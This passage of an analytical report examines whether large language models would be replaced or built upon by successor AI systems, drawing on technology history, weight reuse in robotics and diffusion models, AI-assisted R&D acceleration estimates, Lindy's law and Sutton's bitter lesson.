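According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, these strategies slowed the adoption of fuel injection by about 25 per cent, or one year, and about 18 per cent of car models kept carburettors for a year longer. Firms that only improved their carburettors ended up with fewer and more specialised customers. The research avoids survivorship bias by including failed firms as well as successful ones, but it covers only one industry.

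Hybrids of old and new AI methods have had mixed results. Purely neural systems replaced partly neural ones in speech and translation, but Stockfish, which combines a neural network with alpha-beta search, still wins tournaments. An old method's use in a hybrid therefore does not show whether it will last.

Another common idea is that a threatened technology improves unusually fast. This is called the sailing ship effect, because sailing ships supposedly improved greatly in the nineteenth century in response to steam. Howells re-examined two supposedly classic cases in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (2002) and found the effect in neither. Mendonça used shipping data and maritime history in *The “sailing ship effect”* (2013) to argue that merchant sailing ships modernised before steamships became effective competitors. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella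 then ran a new statistical analysis in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?* (2023) and concluded that the effect did occur.

Researchers still disagree about the case that gave the effect its name, so it is a poor basis for predictions. The carburettor evidence is better, since firms that concentrated on carburettors improved them faster after fuel injection appeared than they had before. In AI, the Montreal Forced Aligner kept improving after neural rivals appeared, but there is no evidence that it improved because of them.

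### The cases compared

In the table below, "yes" means a factor favours keeping the old method, and "fit" is how well the factors together explain what happened. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Old method | Different job | Guarantee | Cheaper | Scarce data | Hard to absorb | Installed base | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess evaluation | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Removed | Good |
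| Alpha-beta search | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Still in use | Good |
| Endgame tablebases | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Optional extra | Good |
| Logic solvers | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Widely used | Good |
| French tax rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still in use | Good |
| Phrase-based translation | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Nearly gone | Good |
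| BM25 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Used with networks | Good |
| Hidden Markov models for timing speech | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly | No | Yes | Still lead | Poor |
| Boosted trees | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Still compete | Poor |
| Recurrent networks | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Displaced, then revived | Poor |

Every method in this report that clearly does a different job from its successor, or offers a guarantee, still has a role. The other factors have been less reliable. Phrase-based translation had a large installed base and the chess formula took little compute, but neither advantage was enough to keep the method in use.

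Hidden Markov models fit this explanation poorly. Networks built for timing speech come close to them on some recordings, so the older models' lead may reflect how little effort has gone into such networks. Boosted trees do the same job as their rivals and offer no guarantee, but they have kept a role for years. Recurrent networks would have looked obsolete in 2020, but they came back because researchers changed the method itself, which no one could predict from a table of fixed features.

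With only ten cases and 64 possible combinations of six yes-or-no factors, it is easy to find some rule that fits every case. For example, the explanation can be made to fit boosted trees by adding that low cost and an installed base are together enough to keep a method in use. Several factors also occur together. French tax rules have every advantage in the table, so we cannot tell from their survival which of those advantages matters.

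### The limits of the analogy

Old methods that keep a role are easier to notice than those that vanished. Suppose that 20 out of 100 old methods keep a role, and that a historian knows of all 20 but only ten of the 80 that disappeared. Two-thirds of the methods the historian knows survived, although the true rate is one in five. Edgerton criticises histories of innovation for a similar bias, because they describe the early years of technologies that later became important, although most inventions are never used. He proposes studying all the inventions of a given time, whatever became of them. For AI, a fair sample might be every method presented at one conference in 1990. The ten cases in the table are not a fair sample, because they are well documented and were chosen after their outcomes were known.

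The date of the comparison matters as well. Electric cars made up about 20 per cent of Berlin's motor taxis between 1907 and 1918. Petrol cars then largely replaced them, but Edgerton was already noting a comeback in 2008. A historian would have classed electric cars as a niche product in 1950 but would not today.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to decide whether to keep an old method, because the rules never change and every game has a score. A company that runs a language model has no comparable score for good advice or clear writing. The company may keep an old component for years because nobody can show that it has become useless, or remove one without noticing the damage.

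Nobody can refute the claim that old methods survive if any lasting influence counts as survival. A testable claim about LLMs therefore needs a date, a role and a minimum drop in performance if the LLM is removed. For example, someone might predict that in 2035 the leading AI systems will still run a language model, and that removing it and retraining the rest with the same computing budget would lower their score on an agreed test by at least 5 per cent.

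### Which factors favour language models?

The clearest advantage of LLMs is their installed base of chips, software and commercial products that already depend on them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware tuned to transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. The warning is plausible, but no measurements support it yet, and the history of phrase-based translation and carburettors suggests that an installed base is more likely to delay a replacement than to prevent one.

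Scarce data could also help LLMs keep a role, because a successor that has to learn a task from its own experience may have few examples at first, while an LLM has already learned a great deal from text. LLMs would be even more likely to keep a role if the successor were good at planning or control but poor at language, because the two would then do different jobs. If the successor were also good at language, the LLM would be doing the same job less well.

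The remaining factors count against LLMs. LLMs don't guarantee that an answer is correct, and running a very large network for each token takes a lot of computation compared with most of the older methods in the table. It also seems fairly easy for another network to absorb an LLM's knowledge, because the LLM can write any number of examples for it to learn from. That might give LLMs a lasting role in training later systems, but it would make them easier to remove from the finished product, as happened to the chess formula.

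## Would later systems be built on top of language models?

A successor to LLMs would probably use the same kinds of chips and networks, and LLMs would probably write much of its code. It might also start from an LLM's trained weights, but that is less certain because it depends on how much of what an LLM learns from text is useful for the new system's task.

The question is conditional on LLMs being superseded, which had not happened by November 2026, when they were still improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, is fixed at 150. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166; Epoch re-estimates its scores as results come in, so published figures can differ. According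 to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. That is 24 points above GPT-5 in 15 months, or about 19 a year, compared with the trend of 14 a year that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024.

An LLM can score highly and still fail to do some of what people want. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

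### Four meanings of "built on"

A new system can be built on LLMs in four ways:

- Weights: its training starts from the numbers that an LLM has already learned.
- Architecture: it uses the same network design, usually a transformer, but learns its own weights.
- Training method and hardware: its developers use the chips, software and training stages that they developed for LLMs.
- Labour: LLMs write its code and run its experiments.

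A system can use an LLM's architecture without its weights, as the chess transformers that learned from Stockfish's scores do. An LLM could also write all the code for a system that doesn't otherwise resemble it.

### Robots that start from a language model

The clearest reuse of weights is in robotics. Engineers turn an LLM into a vision-language model by adding an encoder, a network that converts a picture into lists of numbers the LLM can process like tokens. They then train the combined model on recordings of robots doing tasks, which makes it a vision-language-action model that produces movements as well as words.

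Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, output a robot's movements as text. It represented each movement as eight numbers, which covered the change in the hand's position and rotation, the opening of the gripper, and whether to stop. The developers divided the range of each continuous number into 256 steps and gave each step a token. For instance, if the hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right, each step is about 0.08 centimetres, and a move of 3 centimetres to the right is step 166. The robot's software converts the tokens back into motion.

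The RT-2 team also tested how much the pretrained weights helped by training one version from random weights on the same robot data. That version succeeded in only about a tenth of trials with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, while the same network succeeded in more than 40 per cent when it started from the pretrained weights. A network trained from scratch might catch up with enough robot data, but such data are slow and expensive to collect.

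Starting from an LLM also saves computation. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, combined Meta's Llama 2 with image encoders and learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. This took 64 processors two weeks, or about 21,500 processor-hours. Meta had spent about 184,000 hours on the same type of processor to pretrain the LLM, so the robot training added less than an eighth to that. (The comparison leaves out the cost of training the image encoders.)

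Writing every movement as tokens is slow, so the company Physical Intelligence gave its model π₀ a second, smaller network that produces smooth movements directly, at up to 50 commands per second. In 2025, Google DeepMind built its first Gemini Robotics model on the LLM Gemini 2.0. A later version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, according to the PYMNTS article *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

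Robotics may not need special versions of general-purpose LLMs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6. Anthropic says that the model beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and that its skills extend to tasks it was not explicitly trained for. In a similar test by Artificial Analysis (2026), the LLM practises each task five times with a simulated humanoid robot and keeps only the notes and code it has written, so its weights do not change. Both tests are simulations, and Fable 5.2 still fell about 35 points short of a perfect score on RoboDojo. But if the results carry over to real machines, part of robotics may use LLMs as they are rather than build something new from them.

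### Converting a trained model

Developers can also reuse a network's weights when they change how it generates text, such as by switching to text diffusion. To train a diffusion language model, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a passage and have the network predict the missing ones from the text on both sides. To generate text, the network starts with a row of blanks and fills in some at each step until none are left.

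Two differences make it harder to reuse an LLM's weights in a diffusion model. An LLM's attention cannot use later tokens, so developers have to remove that restriction. An LLM's output at one position also predicts the token at the next position, whereas a diffusion model normally predicts the blank at the same position. In 2024, Gong and colleagues solved the second problem by keeping the LLM's offset, so that the prediction for a blank comes from the position just before it. This kept most of what the network had learned about predicting text usable.

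Two diffusion models from 2025 show how much computation can be saved by starting from an existing LLM. LLaDA started from random weights and learned from 2.3 trillion tokens, which took about 130,000 processor-hours. Dream started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and needed 580 billion tokens and about 24,600 processor-hours on the same type of chip, less than a fifth as much computation. The Dream paper reports better results than LLaDA's on most of the tests it compared. However, Qwen2.5 had itself learned from 18 trillion tokens, so conversion saves computation only for someone who already has an LLM.

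LLaDA's reported results were comparable with those of a Llama model of similar size, which suggests that a diffusion model does not need to start from an LLM's weights. But LLaDA2.0, which scaled the project up to 100 billion parameters, did start from an ordinary LLM.

A transformer can become a recurrent network by a similar route. In attention, the current token has a query q, and each earlier token s has a key kₛ and a value vₛ. Standard attention compares q with every key and passes the results through a function called softmax, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. Without that function, the sum can be rearranged:

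output = Σ (q · kₛ) vₛᵀ = qᵀ (Σ kₛ vₛᵀ) = qᵀS

The bracket contains no q, so the network can store it as a running total S and add k vᵀ for each new token. The result is a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory, which can still use the old weights that produced q, k and v. Removing softmax changes the output, so developers have to retrain the new network to imitate the old one.

In *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), Bick and colleagues converted a transformer into a state-space model in stages. They trained the new model to match how each layer of the original mixed information between tokens, then what each layer produced, and finally the output of the whole model. They used 3 billion tokens to convert a small Microsoft model that had been trained on 150 billion, and lost a little accuracy. Conversion does not remove the weakness of a fixed-size memory. Largely recurrent LLMs can also be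 trained from scratch, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo Hybrid.

In all these cases the new task draws on what an LLM has learned. A household robot asked to fetch "something to wipe this up" needs to recognise a cloth and link it to wiping, and a diffusion model needs grammar as much as any LLM does. These cases are therefore poor evidence about a successor whose task has little to do with text.

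### Systems that start without one

V-JEPA 2, which Yann LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, learned from video instead. During training, developers hide part of a video and have the network predict a numerical summary of the missing part. The summary can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, which a prediction of every pixel would have to include. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, according to the paper's abstract, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces.

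The researchers then trained a version of the model to predict the effects of a robot's actions, using less than 62 hours of robot video. To pick up a cup, the program gets a picture of the desired result. It tries many sequences of movements in the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to that picture. This worked on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. The planning used no LLM. The researchers added one only so the system could answer questions about videos.

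V-JEPA 2 therefore counts against the idea that a capable system must start from an LLM's weights. Like an LLM, though, it is a transformer, runs on the same kind of processor, and is trained in a long general stage followed by a short specialised one. Image researchers were already pretraining networks before LLMs existed, so it's hard to say that V-JEPA 2 got all this from LLMs, and some of it seems to come from earlier work that both draw on.

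### Language models that write their successors' code

An LLM can also help to build its successor without becoming part of it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. That figure doesn't measure how much of the research Claude did.

Anthropic's later measure is more informative. As Globaia explains, the company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from 1 per cent in March. "Led" means that it took a general request and did most of the task, after which a person approved the result. No task was fully automatic. Claude helped to make the ratings, which exactly matched those of staff 59 per cent of the time. Two members of staff agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time, so the biggest problem seems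 to be that the categories are hard to apply, rather than Claude's involvement.

Neither figure shows how much faster the work went. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out. It concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement behind this conclusion. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

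METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If several factors multiplied together to produce the doubling, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. By this estimate, an ablation that removed AI's help would have made a year's progress take about 1.7 years.

The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. When METR included other companies' models, the increase fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In informal polls, staff who used the latest internal model thought it made them up to 12 times as fast, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence.

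Polls like these can differ greatly from the company's overall speed because coding is only part of research. A post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, and the discussion below it examine this kind of bottleneck. If coding takes a fraction p of the work and becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If coding is half the work, making it 12 times as fast makes the whole project 1.85 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the overall speed.

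The bigger limitation is that all this evidence concerns making better LLMs rather than finding a successor. LLMs working on LLMs have plenty of existing code to imitate and benchmarks to aim at, which a new approach would lack at first. Epoch's researchers rated 62 tasks at leading companies and judged that people still decide what to work on, with AI helping them to think. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of benchmark results, shows that the best model in September scored 35 per cent on five tasks that required it to do LLM research by itself. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to get that rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). LLMs will very probably write code for whatever comes next, but it is much less clear that they would come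 up with the idea.

### Alexander's common ancestor

The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He was answering people who say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He argued that whether AGI is far away depends on how new the paradigm has to be.

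Alexander arranges AI's history as an evolutionary tree and asks where AGI would branch off. Neural networks appeared in the 1950s, networks with several trained layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason in long chains of thought in 2024. Because the brain is a neural network, he expects AGI to be one too, and probably to use deep learning. Even LeCun, who thinks LLMs are a dead end, usually says the field went wrong with LLMs, not with deep learning. If so, LLMs and their successor would share an ancestor dating from 2010 or later.

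To estimate when it might arrive, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The rule has a simple derivation. Suppose that an approach will last L years in total and that we happen to look at it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The approach lasts more than t further years if L is greater than T + t, which is the same as T/L being less than T/(T + t). So:

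P(lasts more than t further years) = T / (T + t)

By 2026, transformers had lasted nine years. The chance that they last three more is 9/12, or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that they are replaced within three years. Deep learning had lasted 16 years, so its chance of replacement reaches 25 per cent after 5.3 years, which Alexander rounds to five.

He points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI often predict it will take about as long. Therefore, even someone who is sure that LLMs cannot become AGI should see a substantial chance of AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This conclusion assumes that the next paradigm would be enough, but a pessimist might think AGI needs several more.

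### Is nine years the right number?

The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends heavily on which stage of the tree one counts from:

| Approach, on Alexander's dates | Age in 2026 | Chance of replacement within 3 years | Time until the chance reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought (2024) | 2 years | 60% | 8 months |
| Chatbots trained on feedback (2022) | 4 years | 43% | 16 months |
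| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 25% | 3 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16% | 5.3 years |
| Networks with several trained layers (1967) | 59 years | 5% | 20 years |

The rows are answers to different questions, so they do not contradict each other. But someone who says AI needs "a new paradigm" has not said which row they mean.

The rule also assumes that 2026 is a random moment in the life of LLMs. Alexander himself doubts this because the number of researchers is growing fast, and he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the rule predicts. Counting research effort instead of years would allow for this growth. If effort has doubled every two years since 2017 and keeps doing so, the field will add a third to its total work so far in about ten months, which moves the 25 per cent point from three years to ten months. This is only an illustration, because most of that effort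 goes into improving LLMs rather than looking for alternatives.

The methods in earlier sections provide a small test of the rule. Hand-written evaluation led computer chess for roughly 70 years, hidden Markov models led speech recognition for more than 30, and phrase-based systems led translation for about 13, followed by recurrent networks for only a few. Three of these methods led for nine years, and all three then led for at least three more. If the rule is right, each had a 75 per cent chance of lasting those extra three years, and all three would do so 42 per cent of the time (0.75³), so these cases are weak evidence either way.

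Another part of Alexander's essay is hard to reconcile with the rule. He argues that companies will not risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale, and that if scaling stops working, they will try the proposals they already have and recover within months. If so, when LLMs are replaced depends on when scaling stops working, not on their age. METR saw no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Someone who accepts both views should put the chance of replacement within a year below the rule's 10 per cent.

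The claim that a stall would last only months is also doubtful. Researchers took more than twenty years to find a widely successful way to train hidden units in neural networks. Companies now have far more money and computing power, which should shorten such a delay but doesn't guarantee that anyone will have the necessary idea.

### Would progress continue at the same rate?

Alexander expects a new paradigm to begin "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". Reasoning models, a new stage on his tree, fit his prediction about the starting point better than his prediction about the rate. They took over near the level that earlier models had reached, but Epoch AI's index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reasoning models may not account for all of the faster progress, because Epoch AI dates an acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, five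 months before the first of them came out.

Reasoning models kept nearly everything from the LLMs before them, and the chess engine Stockfish kept its search when it adopted a neural network. A more radical replacement may perform worse than existing systems at first, as neural translation did. V-JEPA 2, for example, can plan how to move a cup but cannot write a program or prove a theorem.

There is also no single rate to extrapolate from LLMs, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without any new paradigm. Globaia notes that the data fit both a single jump and a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Even if Alexander is right about the successor, the extrapolation depends on which of these someone believes.

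The main opposing view is that a system with a different training objective would inherit little from LLMs. Some readers of Alexander's essay argue this in the comments at Astral Codex Ten, drawing on an article by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. An LLM learns mainly by imitating text, and its weights normally stay fixed after release, whereas a continual learner would keep changing its weights as it worked. One reader takes Byrnes to mean that no amount of reinforcement learning can turn an imitator into a continual learner, so developers would have to train a system to learn continually from the start. Another thinks a suitable architecture is missing. A third suspects that the obstacle is mostly practical and economic.

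If Byrnes is right, an LLM's weights would be of little use to its successor, which might build on deep learning in general instead. That would weaken Alexander's argument less than it seems to, because he still gives a change as large as deep learning a 25 per cent chance of happening within about five years. It would do more to weaken his claim about the rate. Developers can predict how much a larger LLM will improve because they have trained many smaller ones, and they would have no such record for a new training objective.

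### When does a descendant stop being an LLM?

If an LLM is a large network trained first to predict text, today's leading models are still LLMs, however much reinforcement learning follows, although one of Alexander's readers wrote that "current AIs are no longer LLMs". LLaDA also counts, since it learned to predict hidden words rather than the next word. RT-2 counts because it was built from a language model, but V-JEPA 2 does not.

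How much a system's LLM training still contributes is a better question than whether the system descends from an LLM. A robot model that began as an LLM could train on movement for years, until nothing it had learned from text affected its behaviour, and it would still descend from an LLM.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured this on a small scale in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They pretrained networks on English text, trained them further on Python code, and asked how much extra Python a network without the pretraining would need to do equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed this formula, in which D is the amount of Python and N is the number of weights:

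data transferred = constant × D^0.18 × N^0.38

When the network has ten times as much Python to train on, pretraining is worth only about 1.5 times as much data as before, so its contribution shrinks relative to what the network learns from the new data. If pretraining is at first worth nine times the new data, it is worth 1.4 times the new data after a tenfold increase and about a fifth after a hundredfold increase. In some small networks with plenty of Python, pretraining even hurt performance. The exact numbers may not hold for robots or for today's much larger models, and the formula becomes unreliable when new data are plentiful.

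On this view, a system built on an LLM gradually stops being one as further training makes the original weights unnecessary. RT-2 was far from that point, since it lost most of its ability on unfamiliar tasks without them. The formula's value also grows with model size, N, so a very large robot model might depend on its original LLM weights for longer than a small one trained on the same recordings.

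## Would language models serve as the starting knowledge for systems that learn from experience?

An LLM would probably be a useful starting point for a system that learns by trial and error, because reinforcement learning needs some early successes to reward. In some games, however, systems did not need to start from human knowledge. AlphaGo first learned Go from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them and played better. Mathematics and programming are harder to learn from scratch, and the best-known successes there began with a pretrained model.

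Researchers call what a system already tends to do, before it has any experience of its own, its prior.

### Why the first success matters

Suppose a system gets a reward only for a correct answer, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a system that makes 64 attempts has about a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, that falls to 0.006 per cent, and the system would need about 690,000 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

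A language network with random weights starts at a much greater disadvantage. If it picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of writing a particular 20-token answer is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. Many different answers may be acceptable, but far too few to make writing one by chance likely. Pretraining removes most of the nonsense, so a far larger share of what the network writes is worth checking.

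Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what happens when every attempt fails. They use GRPO, a common training method in which the model tries the same problem several times. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and the program compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

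Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that problem. The model is therefore least likely to learn from the hardest problems, where it most needs to improve.

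In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei recommends imitating people as a way to get the first successes. Once a model can make reasonable attempts of its own, he thinks it should learn from them instead, because its strengths differ from people's.

### The starting model as a Bayesian prior

Developers often add a penalty that discourages a model from moving too far from its starting point. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π be the same for the model in training. Training then aims to maximise:

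average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result is:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For example, suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and the right one 10 per cent of the time, and the right answer earns a reward of 1 while the wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 45 per cent. With β = 0.2, a weaker penalty, it rises to 94 per cent.

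Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. Here π₀ is the prior and exp(r/β) corresponds to the strength of the evidence. Without the penalty, the optimal model would always give the highest-scoring answer, and models trained that way tend to become repetitive and less fluent. Korbak and his co-authors conclude that the penalty explains the method's success better than reward maximisation does.

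If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the answer's reward. An answer that is only rare can still become the most likely one. If the right answer starts at one in a million and β is 0.05, the formula multiplies its weight by about 485 million, and its final share is 99.8 per cent. But the formula describes only the ideal end point, and a model that never produces the right answer during training will not reach it.

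The Bayesian interpretation also depends on the penalty, which some recent methods for training reasoning leave out. Without it, the starting model still affects which answers training finds, but it is no longer part of the training objective.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, is the best-known critic of starting from human knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation win in the long run. When researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, he observed, it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from search and learning on a larger scale.

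Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. If computing power stayed fixed, adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and the added knowledge often makes that power harder to use.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on human knowledge. Chess is a weaker example than it seems, because Deep Blue combined a huge search with a hand-written formula for scoring positions. Its victory therefore did not show that search could do without human knowledge.

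"The Bitter Lesson" is mainly about knowledge that researchers design into a system, and it's unclear whether LLMs contain knowledge of this kind. Nobody writes grammar rules into an LLM, and its training method can use enormous amounts of computation. But nearly everything it learns in pretraining comes from what people have written. Sutton later called it an interesting question whether LLMs are a case of the bitter lesson.

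### AlphaGo with and without human games

Go is the best test of Sutton's argument because DeepMind trained versions of the same program with and without human games. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, began with a network that learned to imitate strong players from about 30 million positions in 160,000 of their games on an internet server. The network correctly predicted the next human move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of it then improved by playing against itself.

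AlphaGo's tree search worked better with the network that had only imitated people than with a copy trained further by reinforcement learning, even though the copy was the stronger player. DeepMind's explanation was that people consider a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, was given only the rules and started from random play. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, learning from tree search as AlphaZero later did in chess. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a successor to the version that had played Lee.

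The first result exaggerates the effect of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. So DeepMind trained a network of the new design on human games alone. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, getting about 60 per cent right on games from the server, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. Imitating people is clearly a different goal from winning. But the network trained on human games never practised by playing itself, so the comparison can't show whether a program that does practise is better off without learning from human games first.

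The match against Master is closer to that test. Master used the same network design and self-play method as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo. Some of that lead may be due to Master's hand-designed inputs or to differences in the amount of training. Given these differences, Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* is too generous in calling game-playing AI "a clean natural experiment" for Sutton's thesis. The results do show that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go, and that any lasting advantage they gave was too small to outweigh the other differences.

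Go is also unusually easy to learn from scratch. A program playing an equal opponent wins about half the time, so it gets plenty of rewards even when it plays terribly. It can also simulate the game perfectly with little compute, while a robot or a medical researcher has to wait for results from the real world.

### Games that needed more help

StarCraft II, a war game in which players build economies and armies in real time, was much harder. Players see only part of the map and have roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which alone ranked it above 84 per cent of human players. It then trained against a league of other versions of itself and finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

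Throughout reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalised AlphaStar for departing from the network that had been trained to imitate people, using a penalty similar to the one Korbak and his co-authors analysed. In DeepMind's ablations, an agent trained without human data was far weaker than the full version. Self-play also produces winners in StarCraft, but a win comes after thousands of actions, and it is hard to tell which ones mattered. An agent that acts at random is also unlikely to discover a plan such as building up an economy for ten minutes before attacking.

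AlphaStar needed human games, but that doesn't mean every complicated game requires them. In the same year, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a restricted version of Dota 2, a complicated team game, without learning from human matches. It needed the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. Its developers also gave it small rewards along the way, such as for collecting gold, and they used human knowledge of the game to choose those rewards.

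In Minecraft, human examples mattered at first and later became less necessary. In 2022 OpenAI trained a network on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make diamond tools. A network that started reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward. A year later, DeepMind's DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds without any human examples, by practising inside its own learned model of the game. Its task was somewhat easier, because blocks broke faster and single commands replaced the mouse movements needed to craft objects.

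These cases suggest that learning a hard task requires some early guidance, but that human examples are only one source of it. Well-chosen intermediate rewards or a simpler set of actions can also make the first success more likely.

### The exchange between Sutton and Patel

In his September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton why an LLM could not provide the prior for a system that then learns from experience. Sutton gave two main objections.

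The first is that prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, so there must be some way to find out what the truth is. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton argues that an LLM in a conversation has no such standard, because it has no goal and gets no feedback afterwards on what it should have said. It has learned what a person would say, which is different from learning what will happen.

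This is a good objection to treating pretraining as complete, but it is weaker against Patel's proposal, because later training can supply a standard, such as whether a program passes its tests. If a pretrained network learns to write passing programs more often than one that started from random weights, then pretraining supplied a useful initial belief about how to pass, even though nobody pretrained the network for that purpose. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics a special case, closer to computation and planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

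Sutton's second objection is historical. He agreed that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this happens because people become locked into the approach based on human knowledge, and others then overtake them with methods that scale.

"Always" is too strong, because AlphaGo began with human games and still reached a level that no program had reached before. Its developers weren't locked in either, since the same group published a better program that learned without human games about a year and a half after the match with Lee. Companies that have spent many billions of dollars on LLMs may find it harder to start again.

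Sutton accepts some kinds of starting knowledge, and his complaint is mainly about where it comes from. He said that each child has to learn about the world afresh, but a digital system could learn once and pass a copy of what it knows to the next. He thought this would save far more than learning from people.

The two also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton replied that such imitation is a small addition to trial-and-error learning, which people share with squirrels. Both could be right, since a small amount of knowledge learned from others may still determine whether someone succeeds at a difficult task.

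### Patel's reply

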